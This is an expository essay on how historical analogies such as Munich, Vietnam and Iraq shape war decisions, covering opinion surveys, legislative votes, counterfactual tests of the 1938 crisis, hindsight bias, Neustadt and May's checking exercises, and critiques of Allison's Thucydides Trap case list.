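For *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war* (1992), Howard Schuman and Cheryl Rieger asked Americans whether the Second World War or Vietnam was the better parallel for the confrontation with Iraq. They placed their questions in a monthly telephone survey from October 1990 to February 1991, so the data they released in 1993 include interviews from before and during the Gulf War.

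The parallel people chose was strongly related to whether they supported the war. But their opinion may have come first, since someone who already wanted to fight could pick the Hitler parallel when the interviewer asked. Birth year is more informative because opinions can't affect it. Schuman and Rieger found that a person's generation had a significant effect on the choice of parallel but only a weak relation to support for the war.

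The weak relation between generation and support for the war is compatible with the parallel having a large effect or none, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 60 per cent of older people and 50 per cent of younger people choose the Second World War as the parallel, and that choosing it raises support for the war from 40 to 80 per cent. Then 64 per cent of the older group and 60 per cent of the younger group will support the war. That four-point gap would be hard to detect in a survey of ordinary size, even though the analogy has a very strong effect.

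Schuman and Corning (2006), in *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam*, put a similar question about the later war in Iraq to some 4,000 adults in five states in December 2004. Two-thirds of those with an opinion chose Vietnam. The table gives the percentage who did so in each party, by how old they had been in 1968, the height of the Vietnam War:

| | 30 or over in 1968 | 12 to 29 in 1968 | Under 12, or born later |
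|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44 | 48 | 35 |
| Independents and others | 80 | 73 | 70 |
| Democrats | 89 | 89 | 79 |

Party made a larger difference than having lived through Vietnam. In a regression that controlled for education, sex, race and state, living through Vietnam multiplied the odds of choosing the Vietnam analogy by 1.6. Each step from Republican to independent to Democrat multiplied them by 2.9, so the odds for Democrats were about eight times those for Republicans. But people who remembered Vietnam also chose the analogy more often than younger members of their own party, so party loyalty cannot be the whole explanation. Only 11 per cent of the people the pollsters tried to reach took part, though a second survey in Ohio gave much the same result.

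These results give little support to Jervis's theory that people learn most from events in early adulthood. People aged 12 to 29 in 1968 were no more likely to choose Vietnam than older people were. Schuman and Corning suggest that this is because the interviewer named both wars, so people only had to recognise the better match. Youthful experience might matter more when someone has to think of a precedent unaided, as officials do.

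Remembering Vietnam did not clearly turn people against the Iraq war either. Schuman and Corning cite a Pew poll of February 2005 in which 66 per cent of men aged 50 and over wanted to keep troops in Iraq, compared with 62 per cent of younger men. Some of the older men may have thought the mistake in Vietnam was leaving too early. *Generational Memory and the Critical Period*, which draws on nine American surveys from 1985 to 2010, calls the evidence on attitudes to both Iraq wars mixed.

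### Congress in January 1991

Legislators give speeches and then cast recorded votes, so researchers can compare the two. On 12 January 1991 the House authorised war against Iraq by 250 votes to 183 and the Senate by 52 to 47, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the Second World War dominated the debate and that many members compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler.

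Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, tested whether the Munich and Vietnam analogies influenced how members of Congress voted. They concluded that ideology and party determined members' choices and that most members used analogies to justify those choices afterwards. Their study is the most direct statistical support for the sceptics.

The Harvard Crimson's *The War Will Hurt the Democrats* reports that 86 House Democrats voted for war and only three Republicans voted against it. Someone who knew only each member's party could have predicted about four votes in five. Analogies could have made a visible difference only among the remaining members, many of whom were conservative Democrats who usually supported a strong military policy.

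Stephen Solarz of New York, one of the 86, fits this account badly. He had entered politics to oppose the war in Vietnam, but in 1991 he was the chief Democratic sponsor of the resolution. He likened the crisis to Munich and said he had never expected to argue in Congress for war. The comparison may have changed his mind. But his Brooklyn district had many supporters of Israel, which Iraq had threatened, so he had another reason to want Saddam defeated.

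The sceptics' result also depends on how researchers measure ideology, which is usually from a member's earlier votes. A senator who grew up believing that the democracies should have stopped Hitler may have voted for large defence budgets for twenty years for that reason. Once the researcher controls for those votes, Munich will seem to explain nothing about his vote in 1991, although it helped to make him a hawk. Taylor and Rourke's finding is good evidence that hearing or citing the comparison that winter changed few votes, but much weaker evidence about whether the 1930s had already shaped members' views.

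### Iraq in the Commons

On 29 August 2013, eight days after a chemical attack near Damascus, the House of Commons rejected David Cameron's motion on military action against the Syrian government by 285 votes to 272. In *Precedents, parliaments, and foreign policy*, Kaarbo and Kenealy (2016) note that no prime minister had lost a vote on war and peace since Lord North in 1782. They attribute the defeat partly to the invasion of Iraq ten years earlier, which Tony Blair had justified with intelligence that turned out to be wrong.

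Members of every party cited Iraq as a warning. Kaarbo and Kenealy contrast this with Congress in 1991, where the analogies followed party lines, and think it likely that some MPs truly saw a resemblance. But they did not test statistically whether citing Iraq predicted an MP's vote after controlling for party, and agreement across parties can have other causes. John McDonnell, who cited Iraq against the motion, was a Labour MP and veteran anti-war campaigner. Many of the 30 Conservatives who rebelled were hard Eurosceptics and social conservatives who had opposed Cameron on other matters. Labour's leaders had told their MPs to vote against the motion, so most of the votes against it can be explained without the Iraq analogy.

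Even so, the vote was so close that a small influence could have decided it. Cameron would have won if seven MPs had changed sides, and three senators could have reversed the American vote of 1991. A statistical analysis of a few hundred legislators could not reliably detect an effect on so few people.

Word counts can mislead here too. The Remote Warfare Programme's *Pacifism or Pragmatism?* (2018) reports that speakers mentioned the Iraq war 100 times during the debate, but those who did so included Cameron, who spent much of his speech explaining why Syria was different. His deputy, Nick Clegg, argued that it would be a "double tragedy" if the memory of Iraq led Britain to abandon international law.

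Strong's *UK intervention in Syria* compares MPs' speeches with their votes in 2013 and again in 2018, when Theresa May ordered almost identical strikes and consulted Parliament only afterwards. In 2013, MPs who mentioned Iraq were more likely than average to vote against the government. In 2018, the proportion of speeches mentioning Iraq fell by nearly half, and MPs who mentioned it were less likely to vote against May. Strong thinks many MPs had come to see the 2013 vote as a mistake and worried more about being too cautious than about repeating Iraq. Of the MPs present on both occasions, 56 Conservatives and Northern Irish unionists who had not supported Cameron voted with May, while 13 of his supporters did not.

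MPs used the same history of the Iraq war for a different purpose in 2018 than in 2013, much as the sceptics would expect. But the question before them had also changed. By the time of the 2018 vote, the strikes were over and had not led to the escalation MPs had feared in 2013, and May's party had Labour's criticisms to unite against.

People also draw lessons about how to make a decision, a point Kaarbo and Kenealy add to Khong's account. Most MPs who mentioned Iraq talked about procedure. They wanted to see the intelligence, read fuller legal advice and wait for the United Nations inspectors. Jack Straw, Blair's former foreign secretary, said that the intelligence failure over Iraq had raised the bar for military action. An MP could want these steps and still favour punishing Syria. Labour's own motion, which also failed, would have allowed force later.

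Other legislatures have drawn similar lessons. After Vietnam, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution of 1973 to limit how long a president could fight without its approval. The Dutch parliament gained more control over military missions in 2000, after Dutch peacekeepers failed to prevent the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia. Kaarbo and Kenealy also cite a statistical comparison by Dirk Peters and Wolfgang Wagner (2014), who found that parliaments are more likely to have a veto over sending troops in countries that have lost wars and suffered heavy casualties. Like Reiter, Peters and Wagner started from what had happened to a country, so a politician's search for a convenient precedent cannot explain the pattern. But a country may have adopted the veto for other reasons, such as a new constitution written after the defeat.

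### Public votes and private decisions

The counts support the sceptics most strongly for legislators speaking in public on a question their party has already taken up. Members of Congress have to give voters a reason for their vote, and those who vote with their party for several reasons will naturally offer the most respectable one. Strong (2015), in *Interpreting the Syria vote*, observes that Cameron needed to win both the argument and the vote, and that the two were not directly linked.

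Cabinet ministers gain less from a show of this kind because their colleagues know their real reasons, which was part of Khong's reply to the sceptics. They also decide earlier than legislators. According to *Presidential Policy-Making and the Gulf War* (Pfiffner 1993), Bush decided in late autumn to go on the offensive against Iraq, well before Congress voted. He wrote in his diary before the vote, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that he would act even if Congress would not and that its members could file impeachment papers if they liked. A study of the January speeches can reveal very little about how he reached that view. The same regression would also be hard to run on a cabinet, because it has perhaps a dozen important members and the president chose them partly because they agree with him.

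A yes-or-no vote also cannot show whether analogies influenced how a government fights. Khong found that they did in 1965, as well as influencing the decision to fight. In 1991, members of Congress could only approve or refuse a war that Bush had already planned. They did not vote on the size of his army or on when to stop, both of which the memory of Vietnam probably influenced.

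## Counterfactual thought experiments as tests of historical lessons

Members of Congress who cited Munich in 1991 were assuming that firmness in 1938 would have prevented the Second World War or at least made it less terrible. Counting speeches and votes cannot show whether this counterfactual is true. The lesson of Vietnam also assumes a counterfactual, that the United States would have done better by staying out. To test either lesson, people have to argue about events that never happened.

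### Why one case needs an imagined second

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, explains why this problem affects every causal claim about a single event. To test whether one thing caused another, a researcher has to compare a case with the cause to a case without it. Statisticians judge whether there are enough cases by working out the degrees of freedom: they start with how many cases they have, subtract one for each suspected cause, and then subtract one more. One war and one suspected cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is too few to support a causal conclusion. The researcher must either find more real cases or imagine a case without the cause.

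One could compare 1938 with other disputes in which a strong state demanded territory, but those disputes would differ from Munich in many respects, and few of the states concerned had a leader like Hitler. The alternative is to keep 1938 as it was except for British and French policy, and to argue from general principles and known facts about what would have happened next. Nobody can observe that outcome, so the argument is only as good as those principles and facts. Fearon points out that statisticians depend on counterfactuals too. When they compare states that resisted with states that gave way, they assume that those that gave way would have fared like the others if they had resisted.

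Stating a counterfactual openly lets critics challenge it. Stephen Van Evera argued that European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated the advantage of striking first. He thought that if they had known how strong defenders were, they would have mobilised more slowly, and Austria's quarrel with Serbia would probably have stayed small. Scott Sagan replied that countries with purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have led to more small wars.

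### Six criteria

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, set out six criteria for judging such arguments:

1. **Clarity.** The writer should say exactly what changes and what follows. "If Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived Sarajevo" is too vague, because Austria might have reacted differently if the assassin had missed him and killed his wife.
2. **Logical consistency.** The assumptions must fit together. Robert Fogel imagined nineteenth-century America without railways and supposed that cars would have arrived sooner, but Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars could also have built railways.
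3. **The least possible rewriting of history.** A few votes in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, whereas a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would need decades of different Russian history.
4. **Consistency with theory.** If someone says that leaders who foresaw four years of fighting might have held back in 1914, the claim rests on the well-supported idea that people avoid costs they can see.
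5. **Consistency with statistics.** A claim that one leader's death would have changed events gains support from Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who found that assassinations affect the likelihood of war and institutional change, while failed attempts do not.
6. **Testable implications elsewhere.** Anyone who says that a dictator would have yielded to a threat should find that he yielded to similar threats at other times.

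Most of these examples come from Levy's *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), which adds two warnings. The imagined consequences should follow soon after the change, because other events intervene as time passes. The writer should also consider whether something else would have led to the same outcome anyway. McGeorge Bundy said of the 1965 attack on the American base at Pleiku that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would come along soon.

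### If Britain and France had stood firm in 1938

The phrase "stood firm" needs clarifying first, because it could cover three different outcomes. Britain and France might have made a clear threat in the summer of 1938, and Hitler might have given way. He might instead have ignored the threat and gone to war on 1 October, the deadline he had set. Or his order to attack might have led German officers to overthrow him. A successful threat would have kept the peace for a time. If war had come in 1938, the threat would have failed, but that war might still have been better than the one that began in 1939.

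Imagining a war in 1938 requires changing very little history. At Godesberg, on 22–24 September, Hitler demanded that German troops occupy the Sudetenland by 1 October. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, then told the cabinet that he could not support pressing the Czechs to accept. The Royal Navy mobilised on 28 September, and that day Hitler agreed to a conference at Mussolini's request. If Hitler had refused, Britain and France would probably have been at war with Germany within days, with Chamberlain still prime minister.

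Britain would have made a firm threat in the summer of 1938 only if Chamberlain had thought differently or someone else had been prime minister, and what follows depends on the reason for that change. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), Virmajoki illustrates the difficulty with his breakfast. If he has no oatmeal because his children ate it, he eats bread, but if he never went shopping, he has no bread either. He suggests imagining the oatmeal gone and everything else unchanged. That is harder to do with a government. Britain would have made Churchill prime minister in early 1938 only if many Conservatives had already turned against appeasement. Such a country would probably have rearmed sooner, and Hitler might have treated it differently long before September.

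British opinion also limited what any prime minister could do. In a poll of March 1938, 33 per cent wanted Britain to promise to help Czechoslovakia and 43 per cent did not. Opinion hardened after Godesberg, though crowds still cheered Chamberlain when he came home from Munich. The Dominions were more reluctant. South Africa's government intended to stay neutral in 1938, and its parliament chose war a year later by only 80 votes to 67. Chamberlain could probably have led Britain into war in autumn 1938, but with less support at home and abroad than he had after German troops entered Prague.

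**Would Hitler have backed down?** The sixth criterion helps here because Hitler faced threats at other times. In May 1938, after false reports of German troop movements, Czechoslovakia called up reservists, and Britain and France warned Germany. No attack came, and foreign newspapers said that Hitler had lost his nerve. On 30 May he signed a directive declaring his unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia. In September he gave up an immediate attack in return for nearly everything he had demanded. In August 1939, after Britain signed a treaty with Poland and Mussolini declined to join him, he delayed his invasion of Poland by six days.

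A few days before that invasion, Hitler told his generals that he had seen his enemies at Munich and that they were little worms. This is good evidence for part of the usual lesson, since it suggests the concession had taught him to discount threats. But he had also just secured his pact with Stalin, so it is hard to say how much Munich contributed to his confidence.

**Would the officers have overthrown Hitler?** General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, and General Erwin von Witzleben, who commanded the troops around Berlin, were among the officers who planned to seize Hitler if he ordered the attack. In August their ally Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin went to London to ask for a clear British warning. Chamberlain discounted what he said and compared him to the Jacobites, exiles at the French court who had wanted help to overthrow the English king.

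The plotters planned to act once Hitler ordered an attack, so a threat that made him back down would have left him in power. People who claim that firmness would have both deterred Hitler and led to his overthrow are therefore breaking the rule of logical consistency. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half succeeded, but their figures leave out plots that nobody carried out. This plot might well have gone no further even if Hitler had ordered the attack. Much of the evidence for it comes from what survivors said after the war, when they had good reason to stress their resistance. In November 1939 Halder was again planning a coup, this time to stop the attack on France, and he abandoned it after Hitler shouted at the army's commander.

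**Would the war have gone better?** Britain was much weaker in the air in September 1938 than a year later. Only about five of its 29 fighter squadrons had modern Hurricanes, and radar covered little beyond the Thames estuary. By September 1939 most squadrons had modern fighters, and radar stations stood along the east and south coasts. But Germany was not ready to bomb Britain in 1938 either. General Hellmuth Felmy, whom the Luftwaffe had told to study the question, reported that September that the Luftwaffe could not win such a war with the aircraft and bases it had. British planners had expected bombing to cause 600,000 deaths in the first two months, but German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war.

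On land, the extra year helped Germany more. Czechoslovakia mobilised over a million men, and its roughly 35 divisions would have faced about as many German ones. Its forts were strong in the north but weak along the border with Austria, which Germany had annexed in March. General Alfred Jodl said at his Nuremberg trial that only five regular and seven reserve divisions had guarded Germany's western border, behind fortifications that were still being built. When Germany occupied Prague, it took the Czech army's weapons. Three of the ten armoured divisions that invaded France in 1940 relied on Czech tanks.

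To exploit Germany's weakness in the west, France would have had to attack, but the French commander, General Maurice Gamelin, planned a cautious advance. In September 1939, with most of the German army in Poland, his troops moved a few miles into the Saarland and then withdrew. There is little reason to think he would have been bolder in September 1938.

Soviet intentions are the hardest to judge, and historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant to fight. The Soviet Union had promised to help Czechoslovakia only if France did, and its troops would have had to cross Poland, which refused, or Romania, which was reluctant. Stalin moved about 30 divisions towards the western border, but his purges had removed many of the officers who would have led them. Even a neutral Soviet Union would have been better for Britain and France than the one that signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and sold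 him oil and grain.

An argument for a quick victory depends on several uncertain steps going well. If there are five, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Levy gives this as a reason to distrust long, detailed scenarios. The claim that the Czechs would have held out for some weeks is much safer than the claim that Germany would have surrendered by 1940.

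### Was Chamberlain buying time?

In 2008 Norrin Ripsman and Levy argued in the journal *International Security* that British leaders understood the German threat and appeased Hitler mainly to gain time to rearm. The military advice supports their argument. On 20 September 1938 General Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, wrote that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months than immediately.

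Andrew Barros, Talbot Imlay and Evan Resnick disputed this reading in the same journal the next year. Some of Chamberlain's words are hard to reconcile with it. On 24 September he told the cabinet that Hitler would not deliberately deceive a man he respected. A month after Munich he complained that people were putting too much emphasis on rearmament, as though the agreement had made more of it necessary. He did want more fighters, but a leader can rearm as insurance while hoping for a lasting peace. Chamberlain probably did hope for one, while his military advisers cared more about delaying war.

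Chamberlain may have been buying time or may have believed Hitler, but neither motive settles whether the delay helped. Germany used the year as well. The military historian Williamson Murray compared the two sides' forces in 1984 and concluded that Britain and France would have done better to fight in 1938. He is probably right about the war on land. The case for waiting rests mostly on the air defences that saved Britain in 1940, but Germany fought the Battle of Britain from airfields in France and the Low Countries, which it might never have captured if war had begun over Czechoslovakia.

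This test supports part of the lesson of Munich. The concession failed to satisfy Hitler, and the allies lost an army, a line of forts and a large stock of weapons. The claim that firmness would have kept the peace is much weaker. Hitler wanted to conquer territory in the east, so he would probably have found another crisis if he had backed down in this one, and the only likely way firmness could have prevented the war altogether is through a coup. A leader who cites Munich today can reasonably argue that surrendering a strong defensive position to an expansionist state is dangerous, but has much less support for claiming that a firm threat will prevent a war.

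### Hindsight

Everyone who now judges Munich knows that Hitler took Prague six months later, and people find it very hard to set such knowledge aside. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Those who were not told the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent on the same evidence. Telling people that the Gurkhas had won also raised their estimate of the chance of a Gurkha victory.

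People also misremember their own forecasts. In 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). After the visits, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall or reconstruct their estimates. About three-quarters tended to give higher figures than before for events they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months. According to a line fitted to the data, a student who had given an event a 20 per cent chance and later believed it had happened typically recalled an estimate of about 61 per cent. For events that students thought had not happened, the shift towards lower figures was too weak to distinguish from chance.

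Revising a probability after the event is sometimes right. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls from an urn that holds an unknown mix of red and blue, where drawing another blue ball should make blue seem more likely than before. The occupation of Prague likewise gave real evidence about Hitler's aims. Chamberlain did not have this evidence in September 1938, so it is a mistake to conclude from it that only a fool could have signed the Munich Agreement.

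Warning people about hindsight has little effect, according to Fischhoff's review of the research, *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*. Having them argue that events could have turned out otherwise works better, as does going back to what people wrote at the time. Ismay's note and Halifax's objection in cabinet are useful because both men wrote or spoke before they knew the outcome.

### Experts and their favourite counterfactuals

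In a 2001 study in the *American Political Science Review*, Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to judge near misses, in which a small change would have altered the course of the First World War, the Second World War or the Cold War. Experts tended to reject a near miss when it conflicted with a theory they held. Those who believed that nuclear deterrence was robust, for example, were less willing to accept that the Cold War had nearly become a nuclear war. Experts could deny that the small change was plausible, deny that it would have had the supposed effect, or say that some later event would have restored the original course. The tendency to reject such near misses was strongest among experts who preferred simple, definite explanations.

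That last reply is also one of Levy's criteria, so an expert can protect a theory by applying a sound rule only to the counterfactuals he dislikes. For example, when someone defends Chamberlain, critics of appeasement may reply that Hitler would have started another war anyway, but ignore that possibility when they claim that firmness would have stopped him.

Tetlock and Lebow also studied what happens when experts imagine alternatives in detail. They asked experts to estimate the probability of a peaceful ending and of a more violent one at successive points during the Cuban missile crisis. Some experts considered the violent endings separately, divided by features such as how far the fighting spread and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. This raised the total probability they gave to violent endings. For some dates, the probabilities of peace and violence added up to more than one, which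 is impossible for mutually exclusive outcomes. Open-minded experts did worse here because they found more of the scenarios believable.

So the best remedy for hindsight bias can produce the opposite error. A historian who lists a coup, a Czech stand, a French attack and a Soviet intervention may conclude that a good result in 1938 was likely simply because it is easy to imagine many ways to get one. Adjusting the probabilities of all the outcomes so that they add up to one makes them consistent, though the individual estimates may still be wrong.

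### The historians' objections

Many historians think counterfactual thought experiments are a mistake. Levy quotes E. H. Carr, who called counterfactuals "parlour games", and the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who thought they abandoned history altogether. Richard Evans, a historian of Nazi Germany, attacks them in more detail in *Altered Pasts* (2013). He finds wishful thinking throughout this kind of writing, with authors inventing the past they would have preferred. He also notes that authors who insist that chance governs real events are often inconsistent, allowing no further accidents once they have changed one event.

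Tetlock and Lebow's experiments support Evans's point about wishful thinking. Tetlock and Belkin had also noted with concern that each school of thought can produce counterfactuals that suit its own views. Virmajoki is less worried, and suggests working out what each theory implies so that readers can compare the possible pasts. This comparison helps only if readers can find evidence against some of those pasts.

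Lebow had already answered the more general objection in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000). He argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions, logic and fit with the evidence. A historian who blames Munich for the war is implicitly making a claim about what would have happened without Munich. Lebow severely criticises two recent counterfactual histories, but he also finds many of the proposed criteria too restrictive and offers eight of his own.

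Levy objects to Evans's definition of counterfactuals as changes that lead to a different outcome, because careful studies often find that the outcome would have been the same. Frank Harvey, for example, examined Al Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers and the faulty intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too if he had been president. Other scholars dispute this conclusion, but it is not wishful thinking, because the war still happens in Harvey's counterfactual.

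Evans's criticism applies best to counterfactuals that cover long periods, such as a whole twentieth century without Hitler. Counterfactuals that cover a few weeks or months can expose contradictions, such as the claim that firmness in 1938 would have led to both a peaceful retreat by Hitler and a coup against him. They can also identify the fact on which a lesson depends, such as whether France would have attacked. They cannot establish that fact, and they cannot provide a measured probability because nobody can rerun 1938 and count the outcomes.

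Even with good evidence, historians do not always agree. Lebow thinks the First World War would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination at Sarajevo. The historian Paul Schroeder thinks avoiding the war would have required too many changes. They disagree mainly about whether another crisis would soon have set off the same war, and historians cannot settle that from the archives of 1914.

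## Procedures for checking an analogy, and trials of whether they work

Officials in a crisis don't have time to research the events of 1938 in depth, but in an hour or two they can write down their assumptions and look for other historical cases. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* to teach people in government how to do this, and forecasting researchers have since tested whether a similar exercise makes predictions more accurate.

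### Neustadt and May's questions

The book grew out of a course that the two men taught at Harvard. Alex Keyssar, a historian who later taught it with May, says in an article by Harvard Kennedy School that it was "about how to avoid being led astray by a mistaken analogy". Neustadt and May had noticed that officials started arguing over what to do before they had agreed on what was happening. They therefore put several short exercises ahead of any discussion of options:

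1. Sort the facts into three lists: what the government knows, what remains unclear, and what people only presume.
2. When somebody mentions a past event, list its likenesses to the present one and its differences.
3. Ask for the whole story of the issue, and draw a timeline that goes back to its beginning.
4. Ask what odds each adviser would accept on the presumptions that matter most.
5. Ask what new fact would overturn those presumptions.

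According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), May's rule of thumb for the second exercise was that a group should keep talking until it can name at least three likenesses and three differences. The third exercise comes from Avram Goldberg, who ran a chain of supermarkets. He asked his managers "What's the story?" instead of "What's the problem?", because he usually learned from the story that the problem was something else.

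Asking for odds makes advisers replace vague words with numbers. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the plan for the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance". The officer who wrote the phrase meant about 30 per cent, but Kennedy saw only the words. Neustadt and May named the fifth exercise after Russell Alexander, a public-health professor who helped advise on the swine flu vaccine in 1976. He asked his colleagues what evidence would persuade them to store the vaccine instead of injecting everyone, and they never gave him a proper answer.

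Some analogies are hard to notice because nobody mentions the earlier event. *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), one reader's notes on Neustadt and May's book, describes how Jimmy Carter's staff believed that a new president could get almost anything through Congress in his first hundred days. Neustadt and May saw this belief as a comparison with earlier presidents whose circumstances differed from Carter's. His staff treated it as a general rule, started a dozen projects at once and had trouble finishing any of them.

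### Korea in June 1950

Truman's decision to fight in Korea is one of the book's main examples. In his memoirs he described the choice as "resistance or capitulation" (quoted in Matray 2021). The table shows how a member of his staff might have worked through the first two exercises in the last week of June, using only what officials in Washington knew or could have found out.

| List | Entries for Korea |
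|---|---|
| Known | North Korea has invaded with tanks. The Soviet Union armed it. Both Korean governments have vowed to unify the country. |
| Unclear | Who wanted the attack, and why now? Will China or the Soviet Union send troops? How long can the South hold out? |
| Presumed | Moscow is testing American will. An unopposed attack will lead to others. American forces can reverse this one. |
| Likenesses to the 1930s | A dictatorship has attacked a weaker neighbour. An international body has promised to prevent this. Other aggressors may be watching. |
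| Differences | The two sides are halves of one country. The United States belongs to the United Nations, as it never did to the League, and has an army close by in Japan. The Soviet Union has the atomic bomb. |

The lists satisfy May's rule, but counting their entries does not show whether the analogy holds, because one difference can matter more than all the likenesses. The differences also support opposite conclusions. The Soviet bomb was a reason for caution, but the United States had an army in Japan and could resist far more easily than anyone could have in Manchuria in 1931.

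A timeline would have gone back to the division of Korea in 1945 and shown that soldiers from the two halves fought repeatedly along the 38th parallel in 1949. American Heritage's *Miscalculations and blunders by world leaders precipitated the Korean War* argues that nobody who had followed these events should have been surprised by a civil war. Truman and his advisers instead saw the invasion as a coordinated communist test, and according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Korea and America, 1950–1978*, they did not consider whether Moscow and Pyongyang might want different things.

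If someone had asked what would overturn that presumption, one answer would have been evidence that Kim Il Sung had pressed for the war and Stalin had only agreed to it, which is roughly what happened. *From Korea to Vietnam* points out that Truman's inner circle could not have known about the bargaining among the communist leaders, and suggests that knowing would probably not have kept the United States out. That seems right, because an invasion Stalin had approved was alarming no matter who first suggested it.

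The exercises would have been more useful in deciding what to fight for. Neustadt and May advise officials to ask whether the situation was tolerable before the crisis, because if it was, one aim could be to "put it back the way it was". In June 1950 that meant driving the North Koreans back to the 38th parallel. Truman might still have been tempted to go further once MacArthur was winning, but he would have had a written aim to weigh against doing so. He could also have asked MacArthur for odds on China staying out. If MacArthur had accepted nine to one, he would have been admitting a 10 per cent chance of war with China.

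### From one precedent to a reference class

A carefully checked analogy is still a single case. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal, but the project took eight years. After they gave their estimates, Kahneman asked an experienced colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years, but he had not used this knowledge in his own estimate.

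In an experiment that supports the story, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 123 people to predict when they would finish a computer assignment. Most were too optimistic, but people who first recalled similar tasks were less so, especially if they also explained how those tasks related to the new one. People who did both were twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted as people who did neither.

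Wars resemble one another much less than school assignments do. For Korea, an analyst could have counted invasions of small states, wars between halves of divided countries, or attacks by the allies of a nuclear power. Each class would have given a different frequency, and the last had hardly any members in 1950. The arithmetic doesn't show which class is right. An official who wants a particular answer can pick the class that gives it, much as he might choose between Munich and Vietnam, unless he has to name the class before he counts.

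According to *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, people who don't keep a tally when judging whether two things are related concentrate on the cases in which both happened. Someone who wonders whether appeasement leads to war will therefore think of concessions that preceded a war and neglect those that preceded peace.

### Sixteen rivalries

The best-known reference class in the debate about China comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. He took the idea from Thucydides, the Greek historian who wrote that the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta made war inevitable. In the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, Allison's team lists sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. Allison's book *Destined for War* (2017) made "Thucydides's Trap" a common phrase in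 Washington, and Chinese leaders have also used it.

Twelve of Allison's sixteen cases, or 75 per cent, ended in war. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, calls it naive to read this as the chance of war between the United States and China. Even if the cases were well chosen and independent, sixteen are too few to fix the rate precisely, and a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 48 to 93 per cent. Allison expected this criticism and discusses the small data set in an appendix as one of seven "straw men".

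**How Allison's team chose the cases.** Allison's team took rivalries that leading historians had described as contests between a rising and a ruling power. In the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team says that it sought "the entire universe of cases", not a sample, and that the usual worries about selection therefore do not arise. That follows only if the list is complete, and the team was itself looking for further cases. RSIS (2019), a school of international studies in Singapore, objects that the list includes Sweden's challenge to the Hapsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Austria and Spain, but not Prussia's challenge to Austria, which led to war in 1866. Adding Prussia would raise the rate of war slightly. Omitting peaceful cases is probably a more common error, because historians write less about rivalries that faded away. Adding four such cases would lower the rate to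 60 per cent.

The choice also depends on what "rising" and "ruling" mean. Researchers at New York University who re-examined the project in 2025 point out that the team never formally defined the terms, and the team concedes that scholars have no agreed measure of national power. The project counts the Hapsburgs as the rising power in one case, when they fought France between 1519 and 1559, and as the ruling power in the next, when they were at war with the Ottoman Empire from 1526, so they are classed as both for more than thirty years.

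A rivalry is coded as a war if fighting killed at least 1,000 people in a year. The standard is clear, but the rivalries vary greatly in length. The Ottoman case covers wars from 1526 to 1699, and few neighbouring empires of that period went 170 years without fighting. The coding also records whether a war occurred, but not whether the shift in power caused it. Sweden's king entered the Thirty Years' War partly because he feared Hapsburg expansion, which fits Allison's theory well, but he also had money from France and a Protestant cause.

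**Some of the cases are not fully independent.** After the Hapsburgs captured the French king in 1525, he asked the Ottoman sultan for an alliance, so the Hapsburgs' wars with France and with the Ottomans were partly one struggle. The list also separates Germany's challenges before 1914 and before 1939 from each other and from Japan's challenge to the United States, although the second war with Germany grew out of the first and merged with the war in the Pacific. Counting the two Hapsburg rivalries as one case and the three later ones as another leaves thirteen rivalries, nine of which ended in war. The rate hardly changes, at 69 per cent, but the confidence interval widens to 39–91 per cent.

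The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. All sixteen rivalries involve a rising power, so the list cannot show how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other. European monarchs of the sixteenth century also went to war over inheritance and religion, and the rate for other pairs of powers may have been nearly as high. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, names omitted variables as one of the project's three main faults, along with unclear definitions and biased selection. Outcomes also differ sharply by period. Twelve of the fourteen rivalries that began before 1945 ended in war, and neither of the two since then did. Two cases are too few to establish a new rule, but anyone who thinks nuclear weapons changed the risk has reason not to use the average for all five centuries.

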